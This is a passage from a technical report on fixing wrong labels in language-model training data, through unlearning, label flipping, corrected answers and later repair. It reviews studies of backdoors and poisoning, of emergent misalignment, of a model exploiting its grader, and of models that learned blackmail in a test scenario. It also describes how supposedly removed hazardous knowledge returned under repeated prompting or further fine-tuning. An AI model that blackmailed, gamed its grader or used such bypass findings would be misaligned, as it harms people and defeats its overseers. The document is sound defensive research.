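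Dampening, by contrast, removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only a tenth of the bad pictures, but it achieved nothing on confused labels. The backdoor result is the main evidence that an edit can sometimes do better than retraining. The importance ratios may explain the difference. A few weights mattered up to 800 times as much to the backdoored pictures as to the rest, while no ratio reached 200 for confused labels, where the error was spread over many weights that the model also needed for other purposes. The medical error is probably more like the confused labels, because judging whether an answer should mention a doctor depends on much of what the model knows about medicine.

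Schoepf and colleagues improved dampening by using an importance estimate that produces fewer extreme values and by choosing its settings from the known bad examples alone. In tests where they knew anywhere from one to all of the bad pictures, their version removed an average of 93.7% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 83.4% for the older version and 40.7% for retraining without the known pictures. The average loss of accuracy on normal pictures fell from 5.7 percentage points with the older version to 1.4. But the improved method targets hidden triggers, so these results are no reason to expect it to do better on confused labels.

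In one of Goel and colleagues' smaller experiments, on medical scans with only two possible labels, SCRUB removed a backdoor even when few of the bad scans were known. This is encouraging for preference data. When there are only two labels, moving a model away from the wrong one moves it towards the right one, whereas with ten classes, a model moved away from "cat" could end up at "dog" or "truck". The same reasoning applies to preference pairs, except where both answers are bad.

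The known errors can also help a developer find the rest. Goel and colleagues note that finding them may be impossible when the known set is small and the corruption is subtle. It is easy in the medical example, because anyone reading the 120 known cases would notice that they involve advice to see a doctor. Judging the medical pairs again would therefore help more than a better editing method.

### Starting from one bad answer, or from no list at all

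Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single bad output instead of a sample of bad labels. They calculate how much each training picture influenced the output, then give the output a random label and blur, rotate or recolour the picture that produced it. They recalculate the influences after each of several such alterations. A poisoned picture's influence drops sharply almost every time, while a clean picture's shows no clear trend. The developer removes the pictures whose influence drops consistently.

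In one test, the method had to find 125 poisoned pictures among 50,000. Across three attacks and three datasets, it led to better removal than five other ways of finding the bad data. It relies on changes that break the link between the bad output and its cause but leave other links intact. For the answer calling ibuprofen harmless, a developer could try rewording the question and swapping the verdict, but the results on pictures don't show that this would work.

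Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, avoid looking for wrong labels altogether. They select the 1,000 training examples on which the model has the lowest loss, and treat these as correctly labeled. They record the activations that these examples produce in each layer, and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting data into independent directions, to find the directions in which the activations vary most. They then adjust the layer's weights so that it responds less to the other directions. If a direction accounts for a share *v* of the variation, the edit multiplies the layer's response to it by

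$$\frac{\alpha v}{(\alpha - 1)\,v + 1}$$

When α is 30,000, a value that worked well in most of the tests, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one that accounts for 0.001% keeps 23%.

When a quarter of the labels in a ten-class dataset were random, this edit raised one classifier's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Retraining on the correct labels gave 92.5%. Across all tests on that dataset, the edit recovered about 40% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, and on a harder dataset with 100 classes it recovered about 20%. Most of the damage remains, but this is a good result for one update that doesn't require a list of the wrong labels.

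The edit helped less when the errors were ones annotators would be likely to make. With a quarter of the labels swapped within groups such as cats and dogs, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 87.9%, and further training on 5,000 correctly labeled pictures did slightly better. The method could fail entirely on the medical errors. A reward model that has learned to mark down referrals has a low loss on the wrong labels and a high loss on the correct ones that contradict them, so the wrong labels would end up in the trusted set.

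### When the developer knows every error

Edits can fail even when every bad example has been identified. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model trained to judge film reviews. They then tested eight unlearning methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples. Some poisons lowered general accuracy, some caused errors on chosen inputs, and some left only a hidden trace. No method matched retraining across all the types of poison.

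The results varied widely, however, so a method's success on one kind of error is weak evidence that it will work on another. In the worst case of the general attack, 1,250 poisoned pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, almost nine tenths of the way to the 89.2% reached by retraining. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. Yet ascent reduced the effects of two other poisons on the same type of classifier, where further training usually failed. It didn't bring a similar improvement on GPT-2.

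Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for why an edit can fail to remove the effects of poisoned examples, and support them with experiments on simple linear models. One is that poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of clean examples, so an edit with limited compute can't move them all the way back. The other is that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean examples don't affect. In that case, further training on clean data wouldn't reverse the change, and the edit would have to use the poisoned examples themselves.

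Under the second explanation, the 95,000 correct preference pairs about other subjects have little effect on how a reward model scores medical referrals, so more training on them would probably leave the error in place. An edit has to use either the wrong medical labels or correct labels for the same questions.

This is arguably a harsh test of unlearning, because the attackers optimised several of the poisons to do as much damage as possible with few examples. Mistakes made by tired annotators aren't optimised this way and may be easier to remove. But 3,000 labels that reward the same fault will also change a model's behaviour substantially, whether or not anyone intended it.

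### Damage to other abilities

An edit that removes an error can also remove things the model should keep. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the original dampening method lowered accuracy on unaffected pictures by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on the other. When Pawelczyk and colleagues trained GPT-2 further with added noise, longer training removed more of the poison, but accuracy fell by 10%.

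Correct labels on the removal list make this worse. Li and colleagues found that ascent-based methods and dampening worked when most of the flagged examples were poisoned, but that accuracy fell substantially when many were clean. Retraining and further training were much less sensitive to clean examples on the list. Applying ascent to a correct label teaches the model the opposite of that label, while retraining without it only loses one example.

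Lists of suspicious labels include many correct ones. Gradient ascent on the 100 most suspicious preference pairs from the influence study described earlier would train the reward model against nearly as many good labels as bad ones. A developer should therefore have people check the list before using ascent, though one that plans to retrain can tolerate more errors in it.

### Suppression mistaken for removal

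An edited model may retain knowledge that it no longer shows. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested this on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They applied three methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, then asked four-option multiple-choice questions. The larger model's accuracy fell from 67% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, so by the usual test the knowledge was gone.

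They then told the models when an answer was wrong and had them choose again from the other three options. The larger model, edited with gradient ascent or a related method that treats unwanted answers as rejected ones, was right 60–68% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Just asking it to reconsider raised its accuracy from about 25% to 41–53%. Even an earlier conversation about an unrelated subject brought back some of the knowledge in this model.

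The third method, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject, held up better. The two models chose correctly 35–37% of the time on the second attempt, close to chance. But the larger model changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, compared with nearly 100% before the edit. Pan and Wang conclude that the apparent robustness may be rigidity, because stronger edits with the other methods also made the models less responsive to correction.

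This evidence concerns facts that the models learned from many documents during pretraining. A preference learned from 3,000 labels late in training may be easier to remove. It also hardly matters whether some trace of the old preference survives in the weights if the edited policy always warns about ibuprofen.

That defence works only if the suppression holds in ordinary use, and ordinary prompts broke it here. Users often tell a chatbot that it is wrong or ask if it is sure. The developer should therefore test the warfarin question on its own, in the middle of long conversations, and after the user objects.

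### Relearning

Later training can undo an edit even if the new data have nothing to do with the old error. Łucki (2025) reports in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of models edited with the activation-scrambling method. Pan and Wang cite other experiments in which models regained supposedly removed knowledge after training on related text or on harmless, unrelated text.

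Much of this research concerns an attacker who has the model's weights and wants to recover the removed knowledge. A developer that keeps its weights private can reasonably discount this attacker, but it still trains its models further, and a routine update on coding problems could have the same effect as the ten unrelated examples. The developer therefore needs to retest an edit after every later stage of training, which reduces the saving over a clean rerun.

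### Showing that a label's influence is gone

Even a successful edit is hard to verify. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss on an example to predict whether the example was in the training data. If the attack does no better than chance, the developer concludes that the influence is gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of the eight methods they tested did well on this test, although none had fully removed the effects of the poisoned data.

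They revealed the difference by planting a signal before training. They added a known random pattern ξ, with standard deviation *s*, to a small share of the inputs. After the edit, they took the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to each clean input, which shows how the model would respond to small changes in that input, and measured how well it lined up with the pattern:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{s\,\|g\|}$$

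These values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 if the model never trained on the patterns, and their average shifts away from zero if it did. The test needs only one training run, while stronger versions of the membership test need hundreds. A developer could plant such patterns in every new batch of labels, but can't add them after discovering an error. Even if an edit removed the pattern, that wouldn't prove it had removed a learned preference, since a method can remove one without removing the other.

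Choosing the settings for an edit raises a similar problem, because the developer has no retrained model to use as a target. Kodge and colleagues needed about 675 trial runs to tune SCRUB, compared with 16 for their own method, and they warn that tuning ascent-based methods can take more compute than retraining. Goel and colleagues chose settings by averaging accuracy on a validation set with the share of known wrong examples on which the model's prediction changed.

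The second measure can mislead if the developer uses the same examples to edit the model and to check the edit. A reward model might reverse its verdict on all 120 known medical pairs by memorizing them as exceptions, and continue to mark down referrals everywhere else. The developer could instead edit with 60 of the pairs and test on the other 60. If only the first 60 verdicts change, the edit has not removed the rule.

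## Correcting labels instead of deleting them

A developer that knows the right labels can change the data and train on it again, either by rerunning training from an earlier checkpoint or by briefly training the released model further. For the warfarin pair, the developer can delete the pair, flip its label so that the answer with the warning is preferred, replace a bad answer with a right one, or leave the pair unchanged and add correctly labeled pairs on similar questions, such as whether aspirin is safe with warfarin. Replacement matters most for demonstrations, which have no preference label to flip, and for pairs in which both answers are bad.

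### What each edit does to the medical pairs

The formula for random flips gives a rough comparison. With a true preference of 0.9 and 3,000 of the 5,000 medical labels wrong, the observed preference is 0.42. The table shows how the observed preference changes as the developer deletes or flips more of the wrong labels, or adds new correct ones without finding any of the old errors.

| Number of pairs | Delete that many wrong pairs | Flip that many wrong pairs | Add that many correct pairs |
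|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 2,250 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the developer finds half of the 3,000 wrong labels in a set of 5,000, deleting them leaves 1,500 wrong labels among 3,500, while flipping them leaves 1,500 among 5,000. Flipping does better because each flip removes a vote for the wrong answer and adds one for the right one. Once the developer has found every error, both edits give the same preference, but flipping keeps all 5,000 labels and deletion keeps only 2,000.

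Adding new labels is a slow way to outweigh wrong ones. If the developer finds none of the errors, it needs more than 1,000 new correct pairs to restore the right order and about 19,000 to reach an observed preference of 0.8. Labeling 19,000 pairs would cost almost four times as much as judging the original 5,000 again, which would also find the errors.

This arithmetic counts the medical pairs as repeated votes on a single question, so it leaves out generalization between prompts and can't show how far the corrections will spread. A model might learn from a few hundred corrected pairs that advice to see a doctor is good and apply this to every medical question. It might also learn those pairs as exceptions and otherwise behave as before.

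### How hard a reversed pair pulls

If the developer continues training the released model, deleting a pair has no effect, because a missing pair produces no gradient. A flipped pair produces a strong gradient at first, because DPO gives more weight to labels that contradict the policy's ranking. If the policy favours the answer calling ibuprofen harmless by 2, the flipped pair starts with a weight of 0.88. The weight shrinks as the policy improves, falling to 0.02 once the warning leads by 4.

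DPO measures these leads against a reference model, so the choice of reference affects the repair. A new DPO run normally uses the model it starts from as the reference. If that is the released model, all leads begin at zero and the flipped pair has a weight of only 0.5. Corrected labels with a true preference of 0.9 correspond to a lead of 2.2, but the released model already has the other response ahead by 2, so the warning ends up only 0.2 ahead when measured from the SFT checkpoint. If the developer keeps the SFT checkpoint as the reference, the same labels can bring the warning to the full 2.2.

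### Flipping labels in a real preference dataset

Goodfire researchers Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared deleting labels with flipping them on OLMo 2 7B. DPO had made this model comply with some harmful requests, but only when they included an instruction about format. For example, both the SFT and DPO versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also set a 50-word limit, the SFT version still always refused, but the DPO version complied 95% of the time.

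To find the pairs responsible, the researchers had the model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that produced this pattern. Write *h* for the SFT model's activations, averaged over an answer. For each of the 150 requests, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and they averaged the differences to get a probe. They then scored each training pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched the probe:

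$$\text{score} = \cos\big(\text{probe},\; h(\text{preferred}) - h(\text{rejected})\big)$$

In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complies with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the developers marked the highest-graded one as preferred.

The researchers edited the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Deleting these pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and flipping them by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a model judge. Edits based on the probe's ranking worked best at this size, but the two more expensive methods did better for the smallest deletions. Flipping beat deletion only at the largest of the three sizes tested, although the arithmetic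 above predicts an advantage at every size.

Dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four models was cruder but worked even better. Twenty models had written the dataset's answers, and the researchers chose the four whose preferred answers appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. Dropping their pairs reduced harmful answers by 84% without lowering the score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. But if all 20 models contributed equally, this would have removed more than a third of the data, so the comparison with editing 8% isn't even. The choice of models was also unstable, because four ways of ranking the pairs led to four different sets.

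Flipping lowered the GSM8K score slightly, and the loss grew with the number of flipped pairs. According to the appendix, both deletion and flipping made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, but according to the main text, deletion caused no loss on that test. Flipping may increase refusals through pairs like one of the five highest-scoring, in which the user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the flipped label teaches the model to refuse. Developers would disagree about whether that refusal is desirable or a new error.

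### When a flip is itself a mistake

A developer who flips a label assumes that the old label was wrong and that the rejected answer is better. *Clean First, Align Later* compared deleting suspicious pairs with flipping their labels without checking either assumption. It flagged pairs in four preference datasets, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO after deleting or flipping them, and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model. Across five ways of flagging pairs, deletion gave the higher average score in 16 of 20 comparisons. When a majority vote of six reward models chose the pairs, deletion scored higher than flipping on all four datasets, and flipping scored lower than leaving the data alone on three of them.

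The researchers read 50 of the flagged pairs from one dataset to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, and neither answer was worth learning from. Other pairs had correct labels, so flipping them introduced errors. Flipping also fails when both answers are bad, which was the case for about a quarter of the faulty HH-RLHF pairs that Song and colleagues identified.

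A simple calculation shows how accurate a list of suspects must be before flipping makes sense. Suppose a share *c* of the labels on the list are in fact correct, and a share *u* of the labels left off the list are wrong. After flipping, the listed labels have an error rate of *c*. Deleting them leaves only the other labels, with an error rate of *u*. Flipping therefore gives the lower overall error rate only if

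$$c < u$$

If 43% of the remaining medical labels are wrong, a list on which one label in five is correct is still worth flipping. If only 3% of a dataset's remaining labels are wrong, more than 97% of the listed labels would have to be wrong to justify flipping them. The rule ignores the value of having more labels, but it fits the results above. Flipping compared best with deletion when all six reward models had to mark a label as wrong before it was listed, which probably kept most correct labels off the list. Flipping and deletion then each won on two datasets. Under this rule, the 100 suspicious HH-RLHF pairs from the influence study described earlier would not be worth flipping.

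If its records identify all 3,000 wrong pairs, the medical developer can safely flip them after setting aside those in which both answers are bad.

### Replacing bad demonstrations

A wrong demonstration has no rejected answer that could replace it, so correcting it means writing a new answer. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares this with deletion. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice, which cause emergent misalignment, mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. To reduce the compute needed, Epifano trained only a small set of added weights in one layer.

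Epifano drew random samples of 10%, 25% and 50% of the bad examples, then did separate training runs on the original data, the data without the sampled examples, and the data with a corrected answer to each sampled question. Another model wrote the corrections, keeping roughly the length, format and tone of the originals. For the 25% sample, the corrections lowered the average score for how bad the advice was from 81.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training ran for the same number of steps on every version of the data, with three random seeds each. A model judge then checked answers to 56 general questions for signs of misalignment.

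With the original data, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The edits changed that rate as follows:

| Share of bad examples edited | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With 10% of the examples corrected or deleted, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. With 25%, it is 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2), and three judges agreed on the result. Correction also improved the medical answers. Models trained with 25% of the examples corrected scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, across 200 held-out medical questions, than models trained with the same examples deleted.

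Deletion seems to have done so little in Epifano's runs because nearly all the medical advice left in the data was still bad, so the model rarely if ever saw a good answer to a medical question. The overall share of bad data doesn't explain the result. Bad examples made up 33% of the dataset after Epifano deleted half of them and 37.5% after a quarter were corrected, yet correction led to a lower rate of misaligned answers. Deletion should help more with the medical preference pairs, because 2,000 of them have correct labels.

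Correction helped only when it changed the content of the answers. When Epifano had the 10% sample reworded with the bad advice left in, 29.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, about the same as with the original data. Correct answers supplied with the original dataset worked about as well as newly written ones, with misalignment rates of 25.1% and 24.8%. With only three seeds, neither comparison can rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

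Correction also beat deletion with a second model, Gemma 4 12B (by 5.1 points), and with risky financial advice (by 14.9 points). Another test used examples of a model exploiting its grader instead of doing the task, and scored how much a model did this from 0 to 100. Deleting a quarter of the examples left the score at about 63, while replacing that same quarter with honest answers lowered it to about 42. The improvement fell just short of the threshold for success that Epifano had set in advance.

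None of these effects would have shown up on the usual benchmarks. On multiple-choice medical exams, models trained on the original or edited data scored within about one point of the base model, while a judge's scores for their written answers differed by more than 50 points.

Having a model judge read the examples cost a few dollars, and correcting the 685 it rated most harmful lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3%. Correcting examples chosen by an influence method, which took hours on a data-centre chip, lowered the rate only to 25.1%. While Epifano was developing that method, its predictions of the effect of removing groups of examples had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effect, but on 20 new groups the correlation was −0.05.

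### Whether any good data would do

Epifano objects that correction adds good answers as well as removing bad ones, so the main result may show only that good data helps, whatever questions it answers. To test this, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The misaligned share was 23.1%, between 26.8% for deletion alone and 19.5% for correction. Three more seeds gave a similar pattern, but the gap between using new questions and using the original ones was clear in only one of the two sets of runs.

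Adding answers on unrelated subjects also helped. When Epifano added 1,712 model-written answers about home repairs, bicycles, the outdoors and pets to the original data and deleted nothing, 22.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. The improvement was about two thirds as large as that from correcting a quarter of the medical examples, but the medical answers did not measurably improve. Telling the model that wrote the added answers to be careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference.

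Some good data barely helped, however. After deleting a quarter of the bad examples, Epifano added human answers from the Stack Exchange forums on those same unrelated subjects, and 26.3% of the trained model's answers were still misaligned. With a model's rewrites of those human answers, the rate fell to 21.8%. The people who asked the questions had accepted the human answers, so usefulness was apparently not enough, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the rewrites mattered.

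The objection is therefore partly right. Good answers on other subjects can reduce broad misalignment, but only medical corrections also repaired the medical answers, so a developer worried about what its model tells people who take warfarin needs those corrections.

### Keeping the prompts and changing the answers

Deletion and correction can also have different effects when the examples contain no obvious errors. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda (2026) studied traits that a Gemini model picked up from another model's answers. One was the doubt about the year 2026 described earlier. Deleting the relevant prompts did not remove it, but replacing their answers did.

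The same pattern appeared with blackmail. In a contrived test scenario, a Gemini model trained on a stronger Gemini model's answers often resorted to blackmail. Of the 10,000 prompts, the important ones were the 540 in which an answer involved role-play. Using the stronger model's answers for these prompts and other models' answers for the rest was enough to produce the behaviour, and swapping the two sources prevented it. Deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect.

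The researchers considered seven explanations, including that a filter misses mild examples and that the model infers a whole character from the remaining data. They found evidence against some simple versions but could not settle on one explanation. They note that replacement changes the model more than deletion does, because it shows the model what to do instead. Replacement doesn't work for every trait, though. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that an answer was wrong, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

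*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) independently reproduced much of the blackmail result with public models. Training on answers from Gemma 4 31B raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 25.8%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play did not lower the rate, which was 26.2%, but replacing the answers to those prompts with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

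Conmy also tested adding counter-examples without deleting anything. A small Llama model trained on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 prompts learned to deny facts that are politically sensitive in China, although a classifier found only four of the prompts sensitive. After Conmy dropped those four, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts it was asked about. Adding 660 prompts about China, with honest answers from another model, reduced this to about 5%. Adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. The additions made up only 3% of the data, so well-targeted counter-examples can have a much larger effect than the arithmetic for the medical pairs suggests. But they had almost no existing data on the subject to outweigh, whereas the medical developer's new labels would have to outweigh 3,000 wrong ones.

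### Repairing a model that has already learned the error

A developer can also use corrections on a released model without repeating the original training. Epifano started with the models trained on the original mixture, 28.5% of whose answers were misaligned, and trained them for another 107 steps, about an eighth of the original run. The extra training used one of three sets of 1,712 examples:

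| Extra training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chat examples | 14.9% |

A developer could make this kind of repair knowing only which subject the bad examples concerned, without identifying the examples themselves. Ordinary chat data alone removed almost half the misalignment, so the medical corrections account for the further drop from 14.9% to about 2.5%. The repaired models' medical answers still scored 10 to 13 points lower than the model's answers before any of this training.

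The extra training reduced misalignment much more than editing the original data did, probably because its last 107 steps contained no bad advice. The edited datasets still mixed thousands of bad examples with good ones until the end of training. Given this difference, the results don't show that late repair is generally better than a clean rerun, which Epifano didn't test in this comparison.

OpenAI researchers had found a similar effect with even less data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then trained it on correct examples in batches of four. After 35 steps (140 examples), 0.1% of its answers were misaligned when the correct examples were secure code, and 0.5% when they were health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault.

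Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad answers strengthens a "toxic persona", a character that the model learned in pretraining, and that a few good examples are enough to weaken it. But the model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good data on another subject may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the bad data. Wang and colleagues also warn that their results don't extend to every kind of misaligned behaviour. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

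It is unclear how much of the improvement from such quick repairs is real. Epifano cites a study by Rao and colleagues in which most of the apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers matched answer lengths. Epifano's three sets had answers of roughly equal length, which makes the gap between medical corrections and ordinary chat more credible. None of these results shows whether the repair lasts through later training.

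The medical developer already has material for such a repair. In most of the 3,000 mislabeled pairs, the rejected answer is the one that advises seeing a doctor, so the developer could check these answers and use them as demonstrations. It should be careful about asking a model to write new ones, because Epifano's instructions were to give substantive advice rather than a referral, and reusing them here would recreate the original error.

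### When nobody has written the right answer

Good replacements can be hard to obtain because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to improve a set of flawed demonstrations. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
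2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat memorized mistakes.
4. Ask annotators to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace a demonstration if the annotators prefer the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.

At the end of the round, the developer trains a new model on the improved data, starting again from the base model. The method relies on an earlier finding that models trained on flawed demonstrations often answer new prompts better than the demonstrations would lead one to expect. In one example, a hurried worker had explained "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and another worker replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine learning method.

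Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with standard DPO. To imitate unreliable supervision, they had small models write the demonstrations and make the comparisons used to train larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. DPO improved little or not at all on SFT and sometimes made the model worse, while label refinement improved it in all four settings. With a weak penalty for moving away from the SFT model, the DPO model learned the errors in the comparisons, while a strong penalty kept it too close to the SFT model, which had already learned the errors in the demonstrations. Refinement avoids this trade-off because it trains every new model from the base model.

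A smaller study with people gave similar results. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison, and refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. The comparisons were essential, since performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations with model answers without asking anyone which was better.

The method needs annotators who choose the better answer more than half the time. The annotators who labeled the medical pairs were right only 40% of the time, so using them to refine medical demonstrations would replace good answers with bad ones. The developer would have to fix the guideline first. The experiments also don't show that refinement beats reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which the medical developer used to train its policy.

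### Keeping the bad answer and changing the instruction

Inoculation prompting leaves bad demonstrations in the data and changes the prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this with programs that pass the tests they are given but fail on other inputs. They added a request for that kind of program to the training prompts, fine-tuned a model on them, and then used the model without the request.

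The change can work because a model that follows instructions is already fairly likely to write such a program when asked, so the example puts little pressure on it to change how it responds to ordinary prompts. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that requests were better at preventing the behaviour if they had strongly elicited it before fine-tuning. Across four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skills the demonstrations were meant to teach.

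A companion paper by Tan and colleagues, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reported that describing the model as "a malicious, evil assistant" in every training prompt reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained this way still misbehaved under some other system prompts, including harmless ones.

A developer can use this method knowing only what kind of error the data contain, because it can add the same instruction to every example. If the medical data were demonstrations, the developer could tell the model during training to leave out any advice to see a doctor, then drop that instruction in use. The developer would still have to repeat the fine-tuning, and the training data would contain no more good medical answers than before. For the 3,000 preference pairs, the developer knows which labels are wrong and what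 they should be, so flipping them is simpler and also teaches the model what to do.

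## How long the effects of wrong labels last

Suppose the medical developer has trained its released model on corrected pairs, and the model now gives the warfarin warning in every test. The old error could still last in three ways. It could survive the model's later training, appear only in contexts that the tests didn't cover, or pass into other models trained on the faulty model's answers. The developer has to check for each of these separately. For example, a few days of further training might remove the error from the released model but would not fix a smaller model that had already learned from its answers.

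### Fading under further training

Broad misalignment can fade quickly when a developer trains a model on good data, as in the short repairs by Wang and colleagues and by Epifano described earlier. The good data don't have to resemble the bad data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights on bad answers from one dataset, then on good answers from another. Good answers from most of the datasets brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts about 29 subjects, whichever task the bad answers had come from. Routine updates might therefore remove broad misalignment without anyone planning a repair.

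A narrow fault probably lasts longer, because later training corrects it mainly through examples that bear on it. Suppose a model gives bad advice about when to see a doctor, and each example of good advice on that question removes 1% of the remaining error. Halving the error then takes 69 such examples, or about 13,800 new examples if one in 200 is relevant. An update of only coding problems might leave the error unchanged. Wang and colleagues' repair with health advice is consistent with this, because it was less effective against the insecure code itself.

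A repaired model can also learn the old fault again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on reckless answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the reckless answers again. Once they had matched the safe and reckless answers in length, the second round of reckless answers made the model misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with bad medical advice. Before the lengths were matched, the safe answers were much longer, and the repair looked fast and permanent: misalignment fell sharply after 40 safe examples, and the second reckless round didn't bring it back.

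Rao and colleagues go further in their abstract and say that the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared once lengths matched. Their results section doesn't clearly support this, because the caption of the relevant graph still describes realignment soon after the change. The safer conclusion is that good answers can repair a model quickly but don't protect it from the same bad data later. If the medical developer repairs its model but keeps using the misread guideline, the next batch of labels could bring the error back.

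A quick change in behaviour may leave much of what a model has learned in place. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained language models on sequences generated by a formal grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some of its rules deleted. Fine-tuning soon suppressed the behaviour that depended on those rules, but the models' internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training. If the medical developer's wrong labels suppressed the warning without erasing what the model knew about ibuprofen, a short repair can bring the warning back. But a short repair may also only suppress what the wrong labels taught, and later training could undo the repair, as happened to the unlearned models described earlier.

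The influence of wrong labels can also persist outside the weights, in the running average of past gradients that developers save with each checkpoint. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) describes cases where data left a trace in this average that affected the model's output only during later training on other data. With a common setting, the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so a batch's direct contribution halves about every seven steps and is almost gone after 50. The changes it makes to the weights in the meantime remain. A developer can remove any influence still stored in the average by resetting it before starting a repair.

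Deliberately planted faults can last far longer. The same paper cites experiments in which hidden triggers survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training designed to expose them. Because attackers choose triggers that rarely appear in ordinary training, these results are a poor guide to how long an annotator's mistake will last.

### Faults that ordinary tests miss

*Conditional misalignment* tests whether a fault that seems to be gone is still there. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. They asked it eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, both with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure training examples. After training on 10,000 helpful answers, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time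 with the instruction, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The 0.41% rate is low and based on few cases. The researchers repeated the training three times and collected 800 answers from each model, so the rate amounts to about ten misaligned answers, compared with one when they left out the instruction. Most of the effect came from two of the eight questions.

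The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad data in one dataset. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the Python instruction. Some misalignment appeared with the instruction even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Good examples therefore seem to remove much more of the fault when they come after the bad ones than when the two are mixed, though the datasets also differed in size.

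Another experiment in the paper is closer to the medical example, because the topic of the question determined which answers were bad. The researchers trained models on recipes that included a poisonous ingredient for fish dishes and on normal recipes for other dishes. After training on a set in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when they asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, did not fall.

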